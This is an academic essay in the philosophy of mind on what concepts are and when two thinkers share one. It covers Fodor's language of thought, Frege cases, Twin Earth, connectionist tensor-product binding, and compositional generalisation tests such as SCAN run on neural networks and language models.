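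Fodor proposes that to have the concept DOG is to be able to think about dogs as such. McGinn points out in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that this is an ability too. The proposal also explains very little until we know what makes a thought a thought about dogs. Prinz and Clark, in *Putting Concepts to Work*, object that Fodor's theory allows for a thinker who never acts. They argue that in creatures that evolved, thinking guides action, so what a thought is about depends partly on what the creature does. Even if that is true of every thinker we know of, a thinker who never acts might still be possible.

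### Do abilities combine as concepts do?

Nobody can recognise every dog, because some are too far away and others died without leaving a trace. Fodor therefore thinks that a sorting test can require at most that a person recognise good examples in good conditions. He argues that concepts combine in a way this ability doesn't. A goldfish in a bowl is a good example of a pet fish, but not of a pet or of a fish. So someone could be good at recognising typical pets and typical fish but bad at recognising pet fish. Yet if she has the concepts PET and FISH, she can surely think about pet fish.

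Good conditions for recognising things don't combine either. Fodor's example is a night-flying bluebird. Daylight is best for seeing that something is blue, but night is best for finding out whether it flies then. The best way to recognise a night-flying bluebird might be by a song it sings only after dark, and nobody could work this out just from having the concepts NIGHT-FLYING and BLUEBIRD.

Bulov gives two replies. The first is that combining two concepts combines their abilities. If one concept consists of abilities a, b and c, and another of d, e and f, their combination might consist of all six. But he adds that context can remove some abilities and add others, so the result might be a, d, f and g. When people combine SHARK and LAWYER, for example, they think of an aggressive lawyer, not one with fins. This reply describes what people do, but unless we can say where g comes from, it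 doesn't explain how they understand a combination that is new to them. His second reply is that we have separate abilities to combine things, so a person who can spot foxes can adapt this ability to spot black foxes. This is more promising, but he leaves the details to future research.

A better answer is that someone who understands a combination only needs to know how to find out whether something is an example of it, even if she can't recognise examples quickly. She could catch a bird by day, see that it is a bluebird, ring its leg, and watch at night to see whether it flies. This combines her two abilities, though no single set of conditions is good for both.

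Rey argues that Fodor's objections to sorting also apply to Fodor's own theory of content. On that theory, a symbol stands for horses partly because horses cause it, which they do only in suitable conditions. Fodor can answer that these conditions help to fix what each simple symbol stands for, and that we combine what the symbols stand for, not the conditions. But an ability theorist can say the same. Nora's abilities fix what PET and FISH apply to, and PET FISH applies to whatever is both. Fodor's argument therefore works against anyone who identifies a concept with the ability to recognise typical examples, but not against every version of the ability view. This leaves the question of how Nora can combine any two of her concepts. Inner words provide an answer, but saying that she has an ability to combine abilities so far mainly restates what we want to explain.

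### Can someone lose the ability and keep the concept?

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that a person can lose an ability but keep the knowledge behind it. Heck reports Chomsky's example of an English speaker who loses the ability to speak or understand English after an injury. When she recovers, her English comes back, but she still can't speak Japanese, which she never knew. So something must have remained in her while she couldn't speak English, and Chomsky thought her knowledge of English consists in that, not in the ability.

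McGinn compares concepts to legs, which a paralysed person may have without being able to walk. Similarly, someone with a splitting headache, or with damage to the part of the brain used for thinking, may still have the concept CAT but be unable to think about cats. McGinn infers that a concept is the basis of an ability to think, and suggests that this basis is a mental representation.

The usual reply is that the same is true of swimming, as Chomsky himself noticed. A swimmer with a broken arm can't swim today, but she won't need lessons when it heals. In one sense she can swim and in another she can't, and nobody concludes that swimming isn't an ability. We can describe the injured speaker in the same way. If the speaker had to relearn English from scratch, we would say that she had lost both the ability and the knowledge. McGinn also suggests that someone who was never able to think could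 have innate concepts, but this will seem possible only to those who already believe that concepts are items stored in the mind.

This reply works, but it gives the physical basis of the ability a larger role. While the injured speaker is silent, nothing she does shows that she still has the concept CAT. If we say she still has it, we must be relying on the lasting state that will let her use it again. It doesn't follow that this state represents cats, any more than the state that lets an injured swimmer swim again has to represent water.

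### Why Dummett gave up purely practical abilities

In "What is a Theory of Meaning?" (1975), Dummett described a theory of what the words of a language mean as a "theoretical representation of a practical ability". On this view, the theory divides a speaker's ability to speak the language into smaller abilities, one for each word, and describes how they work together, but the speaker does not literally know the theory. Hacker doubts that it makes sense to represent an ability by a theory. Heck thinks Dummett gave up this view and appealed to implicit knowledge instead, partly because he saw the force of McDowell's criticisms.

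McDowell presented Dummett with a dilemma. Suppose Nora says "There's a cat on the roof". If we describe only the sounds she makes and the circumstances in which she makes them, we leave out why it is sensible for her to make them. If we say she is telling someone that there is a cat on the roof, we describe a rational action but take the meaning of her words for granted.

Heck agrees that the comparison with swimming fails. Fish can swim, and we can say what swimming is without mentioning anyone's thoughts, but it would be absurd to suppose that someone could express a thought in words without being able to have it. Heck uses an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a professor writes in a reference only that a student is punctual and has excellent penmanship. Readers infer that he has a low opinion of the student because they ask why he chose to say just that. They can ask this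 only because he meant to say it and knew what his words meant. In *Should We Be Modest?*, Özaltun (2022) makes the related point that a cyclist doesn't have to know how she moves her legs, but a speaker normally utters her words intentionally.

Heck avoids the dilemma by describing the use of words in terms of what speakers believe and intend, without assuming that they already have the particular concept we want to explain. For example, we could explain understanding past-tense sentences by mentioning beliefs about the present but not beliefs about the past. Özaltun objects that this still assumes a general capacity for thought, whereas Dummett wanted to study thought through language. This seems right as an objection to Dummett's larger project, but someone who only wants to explain what it is to have the concept CAT can assume that Nora can think about other things. It is harder to describe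 her abilities with cats without saying that they are abilities to think or talk about cats. Peacocke comes close to doing this for AND, but nobody has given an equally exact account of CAT.

According to Heck, Dummett later found even the appeal to implicit knowledge unhelpful and never settled on a replacement. Dummett's own question about inner items also applies to implicit knowledge, because we can ask what makes a piece of it about cats.

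### Do the right abilities need the right inner causes?

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour as sensibly as a person. Its programmers have listed every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

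Nobody could build this machine, because 26 letters and a space can form 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, strings of a hundred characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block wanted to show only that perfect conversation without intelligence is conceivable. The machine could talk about cats for an hour, yet all the intelligence in its replies would belong to its programmers.

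An ability theorist might answer that the machine only seems to have the abilities of someone who has the concept CAT. When Nora thinks that cats sleep a lot and that cats chase mice, she exercises the same ability in both thoughts. The table's entries for two conversations about cats are independent, so we could delete one without changing the other. This answer is better than objecting that the machine can't recognise a cat when it sees one, or carry on after the hour is up, because we can imagine a larger table that covers what a camera records and lasts for a human lifetime.

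Evans described a test for this difference. Imagine a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form 100 simple sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately, and another has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. They may use all 100 sentences in the same way. But if each learns a sentence with a new name, only the second will immediately understand the other nine sentences that contain the name. If she forgets a name, she is likely to lose all ten of its sentences at once. Evans thought that we can credit a speaker with knowledge of a word if a single state in her explains how she understands all the sentences that contain it.

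This gives the ability theorist a good reason to say that Block's machine lacks the concept CAT. But she must then accept that having the concept depends partly on what goes on inside the thinker, because the machine and Nora could behave in the same way. Something in Nora must contribute to all her thoughts about cats. An ability theorist may still deny that it represents cats. Perhaps it is a lasting structure that Nora uses in many thoughts, as she uses the same leg muscles to walk and to swim, and muscles don't represent anything. The pattern of learning and forgetting couldn't rule this out. The case for a representation would be stronger if something occurred in Nora each time she thought about cats, if it combined with whatever occurs when she thinks about sleeping, and if it sometimes occurred by mistake when she saw a fox.

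## When do two people have the same concept?

Nora says that cats make good pets, and her brother Sam says they don't. They disagree only if Sam denies what Nora asserts, and he can't do that unless they are both thinking of cats. Explanations of what people do also depend on shared concepts. Glock quotes Fodor's warning that if everyone else's concept WATER were different from his, it would be "literally true that only I have ever wanted a drink of water". The generalisation that thirsty people seek water would then apply to only one person. Fodor therefore required any theory of concepts to make them shareable.

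But concepts must also be fine enough to explain how Sam can believe that George Orwell wrote *1984* and doubt that Eric Blair did, although they are the same man. The more finely we distinguish concepts to explain Sam's doubt, the harder it is for Nora to share them.

### Same reference

We might say that two people have the same concept if their concepts stand for the same things. This makes concepts easy to share, since Nora and Sam can think about the same cats whatever they believe about them. When we report each other's beliefs, we often identify them by what they refer to. Margolis and Laurence imagine that Alice sees Bob arguing with Cathy over a parking spot. Alice can tell a friend that Bob believed Cathy had stolen his spot, even if Bob has no idea who Cathy is.

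Treating concepts as the same whenever they refer to the same thing is too coarse for explaining what people do. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, considers the generalisation that sons avoid marrying their mothers. Oedipus tried to avoid it, but he also wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. If he had only one concept of her, we can't explain why he married her. In another of Aydede's examples, members of a small community believe that woodchucks are dangerous and that groundhogs aren't. Woodchucks are groundhogs, but we can predict when these people will run away only if we know which concept they are using.

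Philosophers call examples like these Frege cases. They usually involve someone who doesn't know that two things are the same, but which way a person thinks of something can matter even if they do know. A person who knows that every equilateral triangle is equiangular can still notice that a triangle has equal sides without noticing its angles. Margolis and Laurence also cite a study in which American doctors were far more likely to recommend an operation if they read that 34% of patients were alive after five years than if they read that 66% had died.

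### Same sense

Frege would say that "Orwell" and "Blair" present the man in different ways, and that Nora and Sam have the same concept when they grasp the same sense. Peacocke's test for telling senses apart is that concepts C and D are different if and only if there are two complete thoughts that differ at most in that one has C in some places where the other has D, and only one of the thoughts is potentially informative. The thought that Orwell is Orwell is uninformative, but the thought that Orwell is Blair might be informative, so ORWELL and BLAIR are different concepts.

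The test works well for Sam's two concepts of Orwell. It works less well for comparing Sam with Nora, because we can't put her concept into one of his thoughts and see whether he is surprised. We first have to know which sense each of them grasps. Margolis and Laurence raise the old worry about how anyone could grasp an abstract object, and they add an objection from Fodor. We can think of the number two as the only even prime or as the sum of one and one. If senses are also objects outside our minds, why can't we think of a single sense in several ways? We would then need further senses to distinguish those ways.

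Peacocke can answer both objections by saying that grasping a sense is just meeting its possession condition. Nora and Sam both have the concept AND if they find the same steps of reasoning compelling for the same reason. On this account, grasping a sense isn't like looking at an object, which people might see from different sides. But whether Nora and Sam have the same concept now depends on how they think, and the abstract sense does little to determine it.

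### Same inferential role

Perhaps two people have the same concept if they use it in the same inferences. This works well for AND, because a few rules are enough to distinguish it from every other concept. It is much harder to say which inferences matter for BACHELOR. Suppose Nora and Sam both infer that a bachelor is unmarried, but only Sam infers that he is neurotic. According to *holism*, a concept's identity depends on all its connections with other concepts, so Nora and Sam have different concepts. The same would be true of nearly everyone else, since no two people draw all the same inferences. Nora would also lose her old concept whenever she changed her mind about bachelors.

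Most people would reply that inferring "unmarried" is part of having the concept, while inferring "neurotic" only reflects Sam's opinion. That reply requires a principled distinction between inferences that fix a concept and inferences that merely express beliefs, and Fodor agreed with Quine that there isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks which inferences would be essential to SOFA, and it is hard to think of any.

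Aydede points out that drawing the distinction still wouldn't be enough, because the inferences that fix a concept must also distinguish it from all others. The inference that a tiger is an animal is plausibly essential, but so is the inference that a lion is an animal. We could add that tigers have stripes and are dangerous, but someone who has only met tame white tigers might not agree. Aydede concludes that no set of inferences can at once hold as a matter of psychological law, single out each concept, and apply to enough people.

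Inferential role can also be too coarse. Margolis and Laurence describe a man, Bob, who hears people at a party discussing a political writer named Noam Chomsky. Later he hears others discussing a writer on linguistics with the same name, and he assumes this is someone else. Eventually he remembers only that each is a famous writer. Bob now draws the same inferences about both but still thinks they are two people, so he would learn something if he found out they were one. By Peacocke's test he has two concepts, though it is hard to see how the two could present Chomsky differently.

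### Twin Earth and arthritis

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, his abbreviation for a long chemical formula, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. Suppose Nora has a double there who is exactly like her on the inside, ignoring the water in human bodies, and that neither of them knows any chemistry. Putnam argued that Nora's word "water" refers to H₂O and her double's to XYZ. Many philosophers have drawn the same conclusion about the two women's thoughts. If they are right, two people can match in every internal respect and have different concepts.

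Others draw nearly the opposite lesson. When Nora and her double are thirsty, they both go to the tap, and it would be odd if psychologists had to explain each case differently. Ned Block gives a similar example set on Earth. If he thinks "I am in danger of being run over", he jumps out of the way, but if he has forgotten who he is, he may think "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" and not jump. These thoughts are true in the same circumstances but affect him differently. When someone called Smith thinks "I am in danger of being run over", her thought is about a different person but makes her jump too.

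One way to respect both lessons is to say that content is a pair:

⟨what the concept refers to, its role inside the thinker⟩

Nora's concept has the same role as her double's but a different reference, while Sam's concepts of Orwell and Blair share a reference and differ in role. Treating a concept as a pair of reference and role describes both cases well. But two people then have the same concept only if both reference and role match, so we still need to know when two roles are the same.

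In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), Tyler Burge describes a man who has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and now fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines that the man's body and personal history are just the same, but that doctors and everyone else use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that in that community the man wouldn't have believed that he had *arthritis* in his thigh, but would have had a different concept, because the people around him used the word differently.

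One can resist this by saying that the real patient had a private concept that covered thighs, and was mistaken only about the word. But then his fear was true and the doctor corrected only his English, whereas the patient thinks he was wrong about arthritis. If Burge is right, the patient and his doctor share the concept ARTHRITIS even though the patient gets wrong something that looks like part of its definition. That would support the view that people can share concepts, but count against the idea that they do so by making the same central inferences.

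### Same inner symbol

Fodor concluded that inferences play no part in making a concept the one it is, which leaves only its reference and the inner symbol to do so. Margolis and Laurence call the features that let the mind recognise a symbol as the same one again its *mental orthography*, by analogy with spelling. Bob has two differently "spelled" symbols for Chomsky, so he can wonder whether Chomsky is Chomsky.

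This deals with Bob, but it doesn't tell us when his symbol is the same as someone else's. Suppose Anne has one symbol for Orwell, which she connects with the name "George Orwell" and with novels. Bob has two. He connects the first with the same name and with novels, and the second with "Eric Blair" and quite different information. It seems obvious that Anne's symbol matches Bob's first, but Fodor can't say so, because all three symbols refer to the same man and it makes no sense to ask which of Bob's is spelled like Anne's. Aydede first raised this objection, and Margolis and Laurence accept it, though they otherwise take Fodor's side.

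The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what is missing as a formula with a gap in it. If e and e* are events in two brains, then

e and e* are tokens of the same Mentalese type if and only if R(e, e*).

R could be the relation of having the same neural properties, but hardly anyone believes that two people who think about Orwell must have matching neurons. It could be having the same reference, but then Oedipus's concepts of Jocasta and of his mother would be the same. Most defenders of inner symbols have said that two symbols stand in R when they play the same role in the mind's computations. Aydede argues that this brings back all the problems with inferences. To distinguish one symbol from another by its role, we have to say which other symbols it leads to, and Nora's symbol for bachelors doesn't lead to all the same ones as Sam's. Fodor therefore can't reject inferential roles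 as a basis for shared content and then rely on them to sort symbols. In *LOT, CTM, and the Elephant in the Room*, Schneider (2009) treats the lack of any plausible account of what a mental symbol is as a deep problem for the whole language-of-thought programme.

Schneider's solution is to accept holism about symbols. In her 2011 book she classifies symbols by everything they do in a person's thinking, so different people will hardly ever have symbols of the same type. She thinks this is harmless. We need symbols to explain how one person can think of the same man in two ways, which only requires telling apart the symbols in that person's head. When we generalise about many people, we can usually rely on what the symbols refer to, because people tend to know that two names stand for one thing when it matters to them.

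The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *The Language of Thought* gives several reasons to doubt this. Even within one person's mind, a symbol's total role changes with every new perception, yet Oedipus has to keep remembering that he is married to Jocasta. Some generalisations about people concern beliefs in ghosts and souls, and if there are no ghosts or souls, reference can't be what believers share. Psychologists also study the mistakes that people commonly make with "not" and "if", which they couldn't do if someone who reasoned differently with "not" thereby had a different symbol. The reviewer compares a symbol to a bishop in chess, which we define by its legal moves and not by everything players do with it.

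Margolis and Laurence offer Fodor a more modest reply. He can admit that nothing settles which of Bob's symbols is of the same type as Anne's, but still point out that one of them leads Bob to thoughts and actions similar to Anne's. He can then explain their similar behaviour by the similar roles of their symbols, as Block would, without making those roles part of what the concepts are. Margolis and Laurence think the remaining difference between Fodor and Block is little more than one of classification. Public names also help keep people's beliefs similar. If Anne and Bob both hear something new about "George Orwell", each stores it with the corresponding symbol, whether or not the two symbols are strictly of the same type.

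This is convincing about how we explain behaviour. But it means that Fodor has no general way to say when two people have the same concept, rather than different concepts with the same reference. He criticised holists because they couldn't say that people share concepts, and he now has some of the same difficulty.

### Can anything in one head also be in another?

Frege would have thought the whole search misguided, because what is in Nora's mind belongs to Nora. Glock spells out his charge that the type and token reply switches between two senses of "concept". Those who use it to dismiss Frege, he thinks, reason as follows:

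1. Concepts, in the sense of types, are shareable.
2. Concepts, in the sense of tokens, are particular things in the mind.
3. So concepts are shareable particular things in the mind.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Frege's own argument, in Glock's version, uses "concepts" in one sense throughout. Concepts must be shareable, but particular things in the mind are not, so concepts are not particular things in the mind.

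Glock also argues against two possible replies. The first defines "sharing" so that Nora and Sam share a token if their tokens are of the same type. Glock objects that we might as well say two people in different cities are riding the same individual bicycle because they bought the same model. The second reply puts the type itself inside each head, following the philosopher David Armstrong's suggestion that a universal such as redness is wholly present in each red thing. Glock objects that if redness were wholly present in a tomato, we could destroy redness by painting the tomato green.

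Glock's argument works against Fodor, who insisted that concepts are particulars with causes and effects, but Fodor need not give up much. "Word" has the same double use. "The cat saw the dog" contains five words if we count "the" twice and four if we count it once, and we don't conclude from this that words are never on the page. On this point Glock objects only to those who claim to have refuted Frege.

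The reply to Peacocke was that a concept nobody will ever acquire is a type without tokens. Margolis and Laurence add that there is no more reason to think every type has a token than to think every property belongs to something. Glock doubts that there are concepts nobody ever uses, though he thinks there are properties nothing has. In any case, the reply requires us to say what a token of the unused type would be like. Peacocke can do this by stating what someone would have to be able to do to possess the concept, and defenders of inner representations need some equivalent.

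Glock's further, more serious argument is that even a type of representation may be the wrong thing to identify with a concept, because people could use different types for the same concept. In Georges Rey's version of the "city" and "ville" example, a third person uses an image of busy boulevards, and all three can have the concept CITY. Margolis and Laurence answer that we can sort the same tokens in more than one way. Persian and Siamese cats are different breeds but all cats, and similarly the word and the image could belong to one broader type of representation. Glock replies that "city" and "ville" share a meaning but have nothing in common as symbols.

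Margolis and Laurence can agree, since they allow us to sort representations by what they are about, just as we can sort banknotes by value even when they look different. They can therefore still claim that concepts are types of mental representation. But then we can't use the type to explain why two people's representations have the same content, because having the same content is what puts them in the same type.

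### Is similarity enough?

If strict sameness is so hard to find, perhaps we don't need it. Nora and Sam might understand each other as long as their concepts of bachelors are very similar. Doctors make useful generalisations about a disease although no two patients have quite the same case, and psychologists might do the same with concepts.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in *Holism* (1992) that this only postpones the problem. Suppose we call Nora's and Sam's concepts of cats similar because Sam shares 90 of Nora's 100 beliefs about cats. To count the shared beliefs, we must already know when one of Sam's beliefs is the same as one of Nora's. Nora believes that cats drink milk, and Sam shares that belief only if he has the same concept MILK. If his concept is only similar to hers, we have to compare their beliefs about milk, which involve their concepts of cows, and so on. At some point,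 we need concepts, or something else, that are the same and not just similar.

Glock mentions a possible reply from metaphysics, that similarity is basic and doesn't consist in sharing anything. That may be true of two shades of red, but concepts can be similar in one respect and different in another. We can't say how similar Nora's and Sam's concepts are without saying in which respects.

Fodor and Lepore are right that similarity presupposes that something is the same, but that could be the reference rather than the concept. We could say that two people share a belief if they attribute the same properties to the same objects, and let the inferences they draw vary by degrees. Nora and Sam would then disagree about the same cats, and their ways of thinking about cats would be more or less alike. This accounts for most disagreements, but Frege cases remain a smaller problem, because Sam's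 belief that Orwell wrote *1984* would count as the belief that Blair did.

Paul Churchland proposed another measure. He described concepts as positions in a space whose dimensions are the features a brain responds to, so two people's concepts are similar if their positions are close. Fodor and Lepore objected that we can compare positions only if the two spaces have the same dimensions, and different brains may well respond to different features. We can avoid this problem by comparing the distances within each space, as researchers now do with neural networks. If CAT is closer to DOG than to TEAPOT in Nora's space, we can check whether the same is true in Sam's. But we still have to know which point in Sam's space to pair with Nora's CAT.

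## Can a network without inner sentences have concepts?

A neural network's activation vectors do not look like sentences. If the format claim is right that concepts require language-like representations, then either the network has no concepts or its vectors are language-like despite their appearance. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn gave much the same choice to *connectionists*, who model the mind with neural networks.

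### The 1988 dilemma

Both sides accepted that minds have representations. Connectionists labelled the units in their models, or patterns of activity across many units, with what they stood for. The two sides disagreed about whether representations have parts that combine as words do. Suppose one unit in a network stands for the thought that John loves Mary and another for the thought that Mary loves John. An engineer could just as easily build the network without the second unit. Yet nobody seems to have met a person who can think only the first thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn took this to be a psychological law, and a theory that also allows for minds that can think only one of the thoughts doesn't explain why we find only minds that can think both.

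The connectionist could instead use representations that share parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that she has then accepted the language of thought and is only describing how the brain implements it. Similarly, an account of a computer's transistors explains how the machine runs a program, but isn't an alternative to a description of the program. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to such networks, and connectionists agreed that one could build a symbol-processing machine out of a network.

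The dilemma is that networks either fail to explain systematicity or merely implement Mentalese. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because inner symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, as Kenneth Aizawa has argued. A programmer could write a grammar in which "Mary" never comes before "loves", and a creature that used it could think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. The symbol theory explains systematicity only if we add the assumption that any name can fill either place, and a connectionist can make a similar assumption. Connectionists might also explain systematicity by evolution, as David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

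The second half assumes that representations with reusable parts must be sentences. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out one exact method for building them.

### Binding by multiplication

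Smolensky assigned a vector to each thing and to each role in a sentence. For example, JOHN could be (1, 3) and MARY could be (4, 2). The agent role, for whoever does the loving, could be (0.6, 0.8), and the patient role, for whoever is loved, could be (0.8, −0.6). Both role vectors have length 1, and they are at right angles because their dot product, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6), is 0.

To bind JOHN to the agent role, we multiply each number in JOHN by each number in the role vector. The 1 gives a row containing 0.6 and 0.8, and the 3 gives a row containing 1.8 and 2.4. Mathematicians call the result an outer product, or tensor product, and write it with the sign ⊗. We bind MARY to the patient role in the same way and add the two results:

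| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| JOHN ⊗ agent | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.8, 2.4 |
| MARY ⊗ patient | 3.2, −2.4 | 1.6, −1.2 |
| Sum, for "John loves Mary" | 3.8, −1.6 | 3.4, 1.2 |

The network stores only the four numbers in the last line. To find out who does the loving, it multiplies each row by the agent vector and adds:

3.8 × 0.6 + (−1.6) × 0.8 = 1

3.4 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 3

Multiplying the sum by the agent vector gives JOHN, and multiplying it by the patient vector gives (4, 2), which is MARY. This works because multiplying by the agent vector leaves the agent's vector unchanged and cancels the patient's. If Mary loves John instead, the sum has rows (3.2, 2.6) and (3.6, −0.2), so the network can distinguish the two thoughts although both contain the same concepts. A fuller version would have a third role for LOVES and much longer vectors.

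With this method, binding a whole sentence to a role in a longer one, as in "Nora thinks that John loves Mary", adds a dimension to the table of numbers, and the table grows with each further level. Later researchers compressed the result back to a fixed length, but the network then recovers the parts only approximately.

### Are the recovered parts constituents?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that these are not constituents in the sense that matters. On their definition, one expression is a classical constituent of another only if a token of the first occurs whenever a token of the second does. A written token of "John loves Mary" contains a token of "John", but the pattern for John, (1, 3), does not occur in the four numbers that stand for John's loving Mary. The network has only the total 3.8, which is the sum of 0.6 from John and 3.2 from Mary, but equally of 1.9 and 1.9.

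Fodor and McLaughlin granted that such vectors have constituents "in an extended sense", but argued that these can't explain systematic inference, because a constituent that isn't present can't cause anything. The classical explanation was that a single operation derives "p" from "p and q", whatever p and q are.

A tensor-product network can do the same. If it binds p to a left-hand role and q to a right-hand one, multiplying by the left-hand role vector always produces p. It can also respond to structure without recovering the parts at all. Suppose that it replaces each row (x, y) in the earlier example with

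(0.96x + 0.28y, 0.28x − 0.96y).

The first row, 3.8 and −1.6, becomes 3.2 and 2.6, and the second becomes 3.6 and −0.2. The network now has the vector for "Mary loves John", although JOHN and MARY never appeared separately. The same operation would swap the roles of any other pair. So Fodor and McLaughlin seem to be wrong that an operation can respond to structure only if the parts are literally present.

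This doesn't show that the network lacks a language of thought. Eric Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives Smolensky's counterexample and others like it. Aydede thinks that literal parts are only one way to physically realise constituents, and that a network whose operations respond to recoverable parts may well be using Mentalese. On his view, Smolensky has accepted the second half of the dilemma.

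Aydede's definition seems better, because what inner sentences were meant to explain depends on which operations are possible, not on whether the parts are side by side. But it weakens the format claim so much that a network could satisfy it without containing anything recognisable as a sentence. Fodor's stricter definition makes the claim stronger, but Smolensky's network is a counterexample to the idea that systematic thought requires inner sentences in this strict sense.

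### Davies's argument from what a thinker is

Fodor and Pylyshyn were looking for the best explanation of something people can do. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), Martin Davies started instead from our ordinary idea of a thinker. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, quotes the central passages, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who has the concept BACHELOR can infer from "Oscar is a bachelor" that Oscar is unmarried, and from "Elmer is a bachelor" that Elmer is.
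2. These are not two unrelated dispositions. She makes both inferences because she has mastered one concept.
3. So there must be one state in her that explains both inferences and all others of the same pattern.
4. That state can treat the thoughts about Oscar and Elmer alike only if they share some inner feature that it responds to.
5. So her thoughts have elements that recur, as the words of a language do.

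Davies later called this "Aunty's argument", after a conservative character in Fodor's writings who would rather accept connectionism than a language of thought. In *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge* (2004), he described it as "relatively non-empirical". It relies more on Frege and Evans than on experiments, and it resembles Evans's Generality Constraint.

Smolensky had said that in some networks, different patterns of activity stand for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar. The patterns have a family resemblance, but no single pattern occurs in all of them. Davies concluded that a creature whose mind was such a network would not be a thinker. On his view, if scientists discovered that human minds are such networks, we would have to accept that we have no concepts or beliefs. He thought we could rule this out in advance only by becoming behaviourists and saying that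 anything that behaves like a thinker is one.

Egan replies that this is a false choice. People ordinarily take beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour, but they have no views about how the brain realises these causes. Six-year-olds explain actions by beliefs and desires without any theory of mental architecture. Yet behaviour isn't enough for having beliefs. Egan imagines a robot that behaves just like a person, but Martian scientists control its every movement from a distance, so its behaviour doesn't come from beliefs and desires of its own.

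William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that neural networks cast doubt on whether beliefs exist, because a network stores all its information in the same connections. We might say that Henry woke from a nap and forgot that he had unplugged the phone, even if he forgot little else, but such a network has no separate part for that belief. Egan gives a similar reply to this argument: something can be a distinct cause in one science without being a distinct item in another. Geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a single item, but the complicated structure that realises it probably has no special significance in biochemistry.

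Egan is probably right about what people ordinarily believe, but people could be committed to something they have never thought about. Block's conversation machine suggests that they are, since few would credit it with the concept CAT once they learned that it looks up every reply in a table. Egan's condition excludes the machine less clearly than it excludes the robot, since no one is controlling the machine while it talks. So the third step of Davies's argument is quite plausible.

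The move from the fourth step to the fifth is less secure, because thoughts can share a feature without sharing a part. In the tensor-product example, multiplying any thought in which John is the agent by the agent vector produces (1, 3), and a mechanism could respond to that shared feature. The coffee patterns are a harder case, but they overlap, unlike the independent entries in Block's table. A network that learns that coffee in a cup is hot will therefore tend to generalize this to coffee in a jar. A criterion for having concepts that puts this network in the same class as Block's table is too strict. Davies gives a reason to think that concepts require inner states with some unity across thoughts, but such states need not form a language.

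### Do networks generalise to new combinations?

A network could treat new combinations systematically, but trained networks don't necessarily do so. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published a test called SCAN, in which a network must translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. SCAN has about 21,000 commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and varied which commands they held back for testing.

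When tested on a random fifth of the commands after training on the rest, the best network got over 99% right. When networks were trained on commands that require at most 22 actions and tested on longer ones, the best score was about 21%. In a third test, the networks were trained on "jump" on its own many times, along with all the commands for walking, running and looking, and then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The best network got about 1% right, although it could carry out "walk twice" and "run twice". A similar test with "turn left" gave about 90%, probably because left turns had occurred in many other commands during training.

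Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected this from a network, whereas a person who learns a new verb can immediately understand an instruction to do it twice. But the result concerned particular networks trained in a particular way. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni instead trained a standard transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented language. The words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next, so memorising them was useless. The network had to work out each word's meaning from a few examples and then combine the words in new ways.

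Lake and Baroni gave a puzzle of the same sort to 25 people. The words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. If "lug" meant a blue circle and "fep" meant three times, "lug fep" meant three blue circles. People gave the answer the rules required about 81% of the time, and the network did about as well. It also made some of the same mistakes, as Lake and Baroni had trained it to do. On the "jump" test, a network trained this way made very few errors, but it failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer sequences than any it had practised.

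The 1988 argument is that we need to explain why every mind we know of is systematic. This is compatible with someone building a systematic network, so the 2023 result doesn't refute it. But the result does suggest an explanation. The network became systematic because it was trained on a long series of problems that it could solve only by recombining what it had learned. Human infants may face similar problems. If so, having to learn things that require systematicity could explain the law that minds are systematic at least as well as inner words do.

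Large language models make the tests harder to interpret. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave SCAN to an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, with only 14 worked examples. When they prompted it to reason step by step, it solved 16% of the long commands. When they had it first divide each command into shorter ones and then translate these in turn, it solved at least 99%. The model needed no new training, but it had to write down its intermediate results, so it was using sentences in its output rather than inner ones. SCAN may also have been in its training data, since the test had been public for years.

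Tests with invented material avoid that problem. In 2025 Philipp Mondorf and colleagues used puzzles in which a model sees abstract shapes undergo simple changes, such as moving or rotating, and must then apply several changes together. A network with only 5.7 million parameters, trained using Lake and Baroni's method, generalised to new combinations and did much better than three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much stronger models have since replaced those three, so their failure is poor evidence about what language models can do now. The small network's success is more lasting evidence, because it shows that this kind of generalisation requires neither a large network nor built-in symbols.

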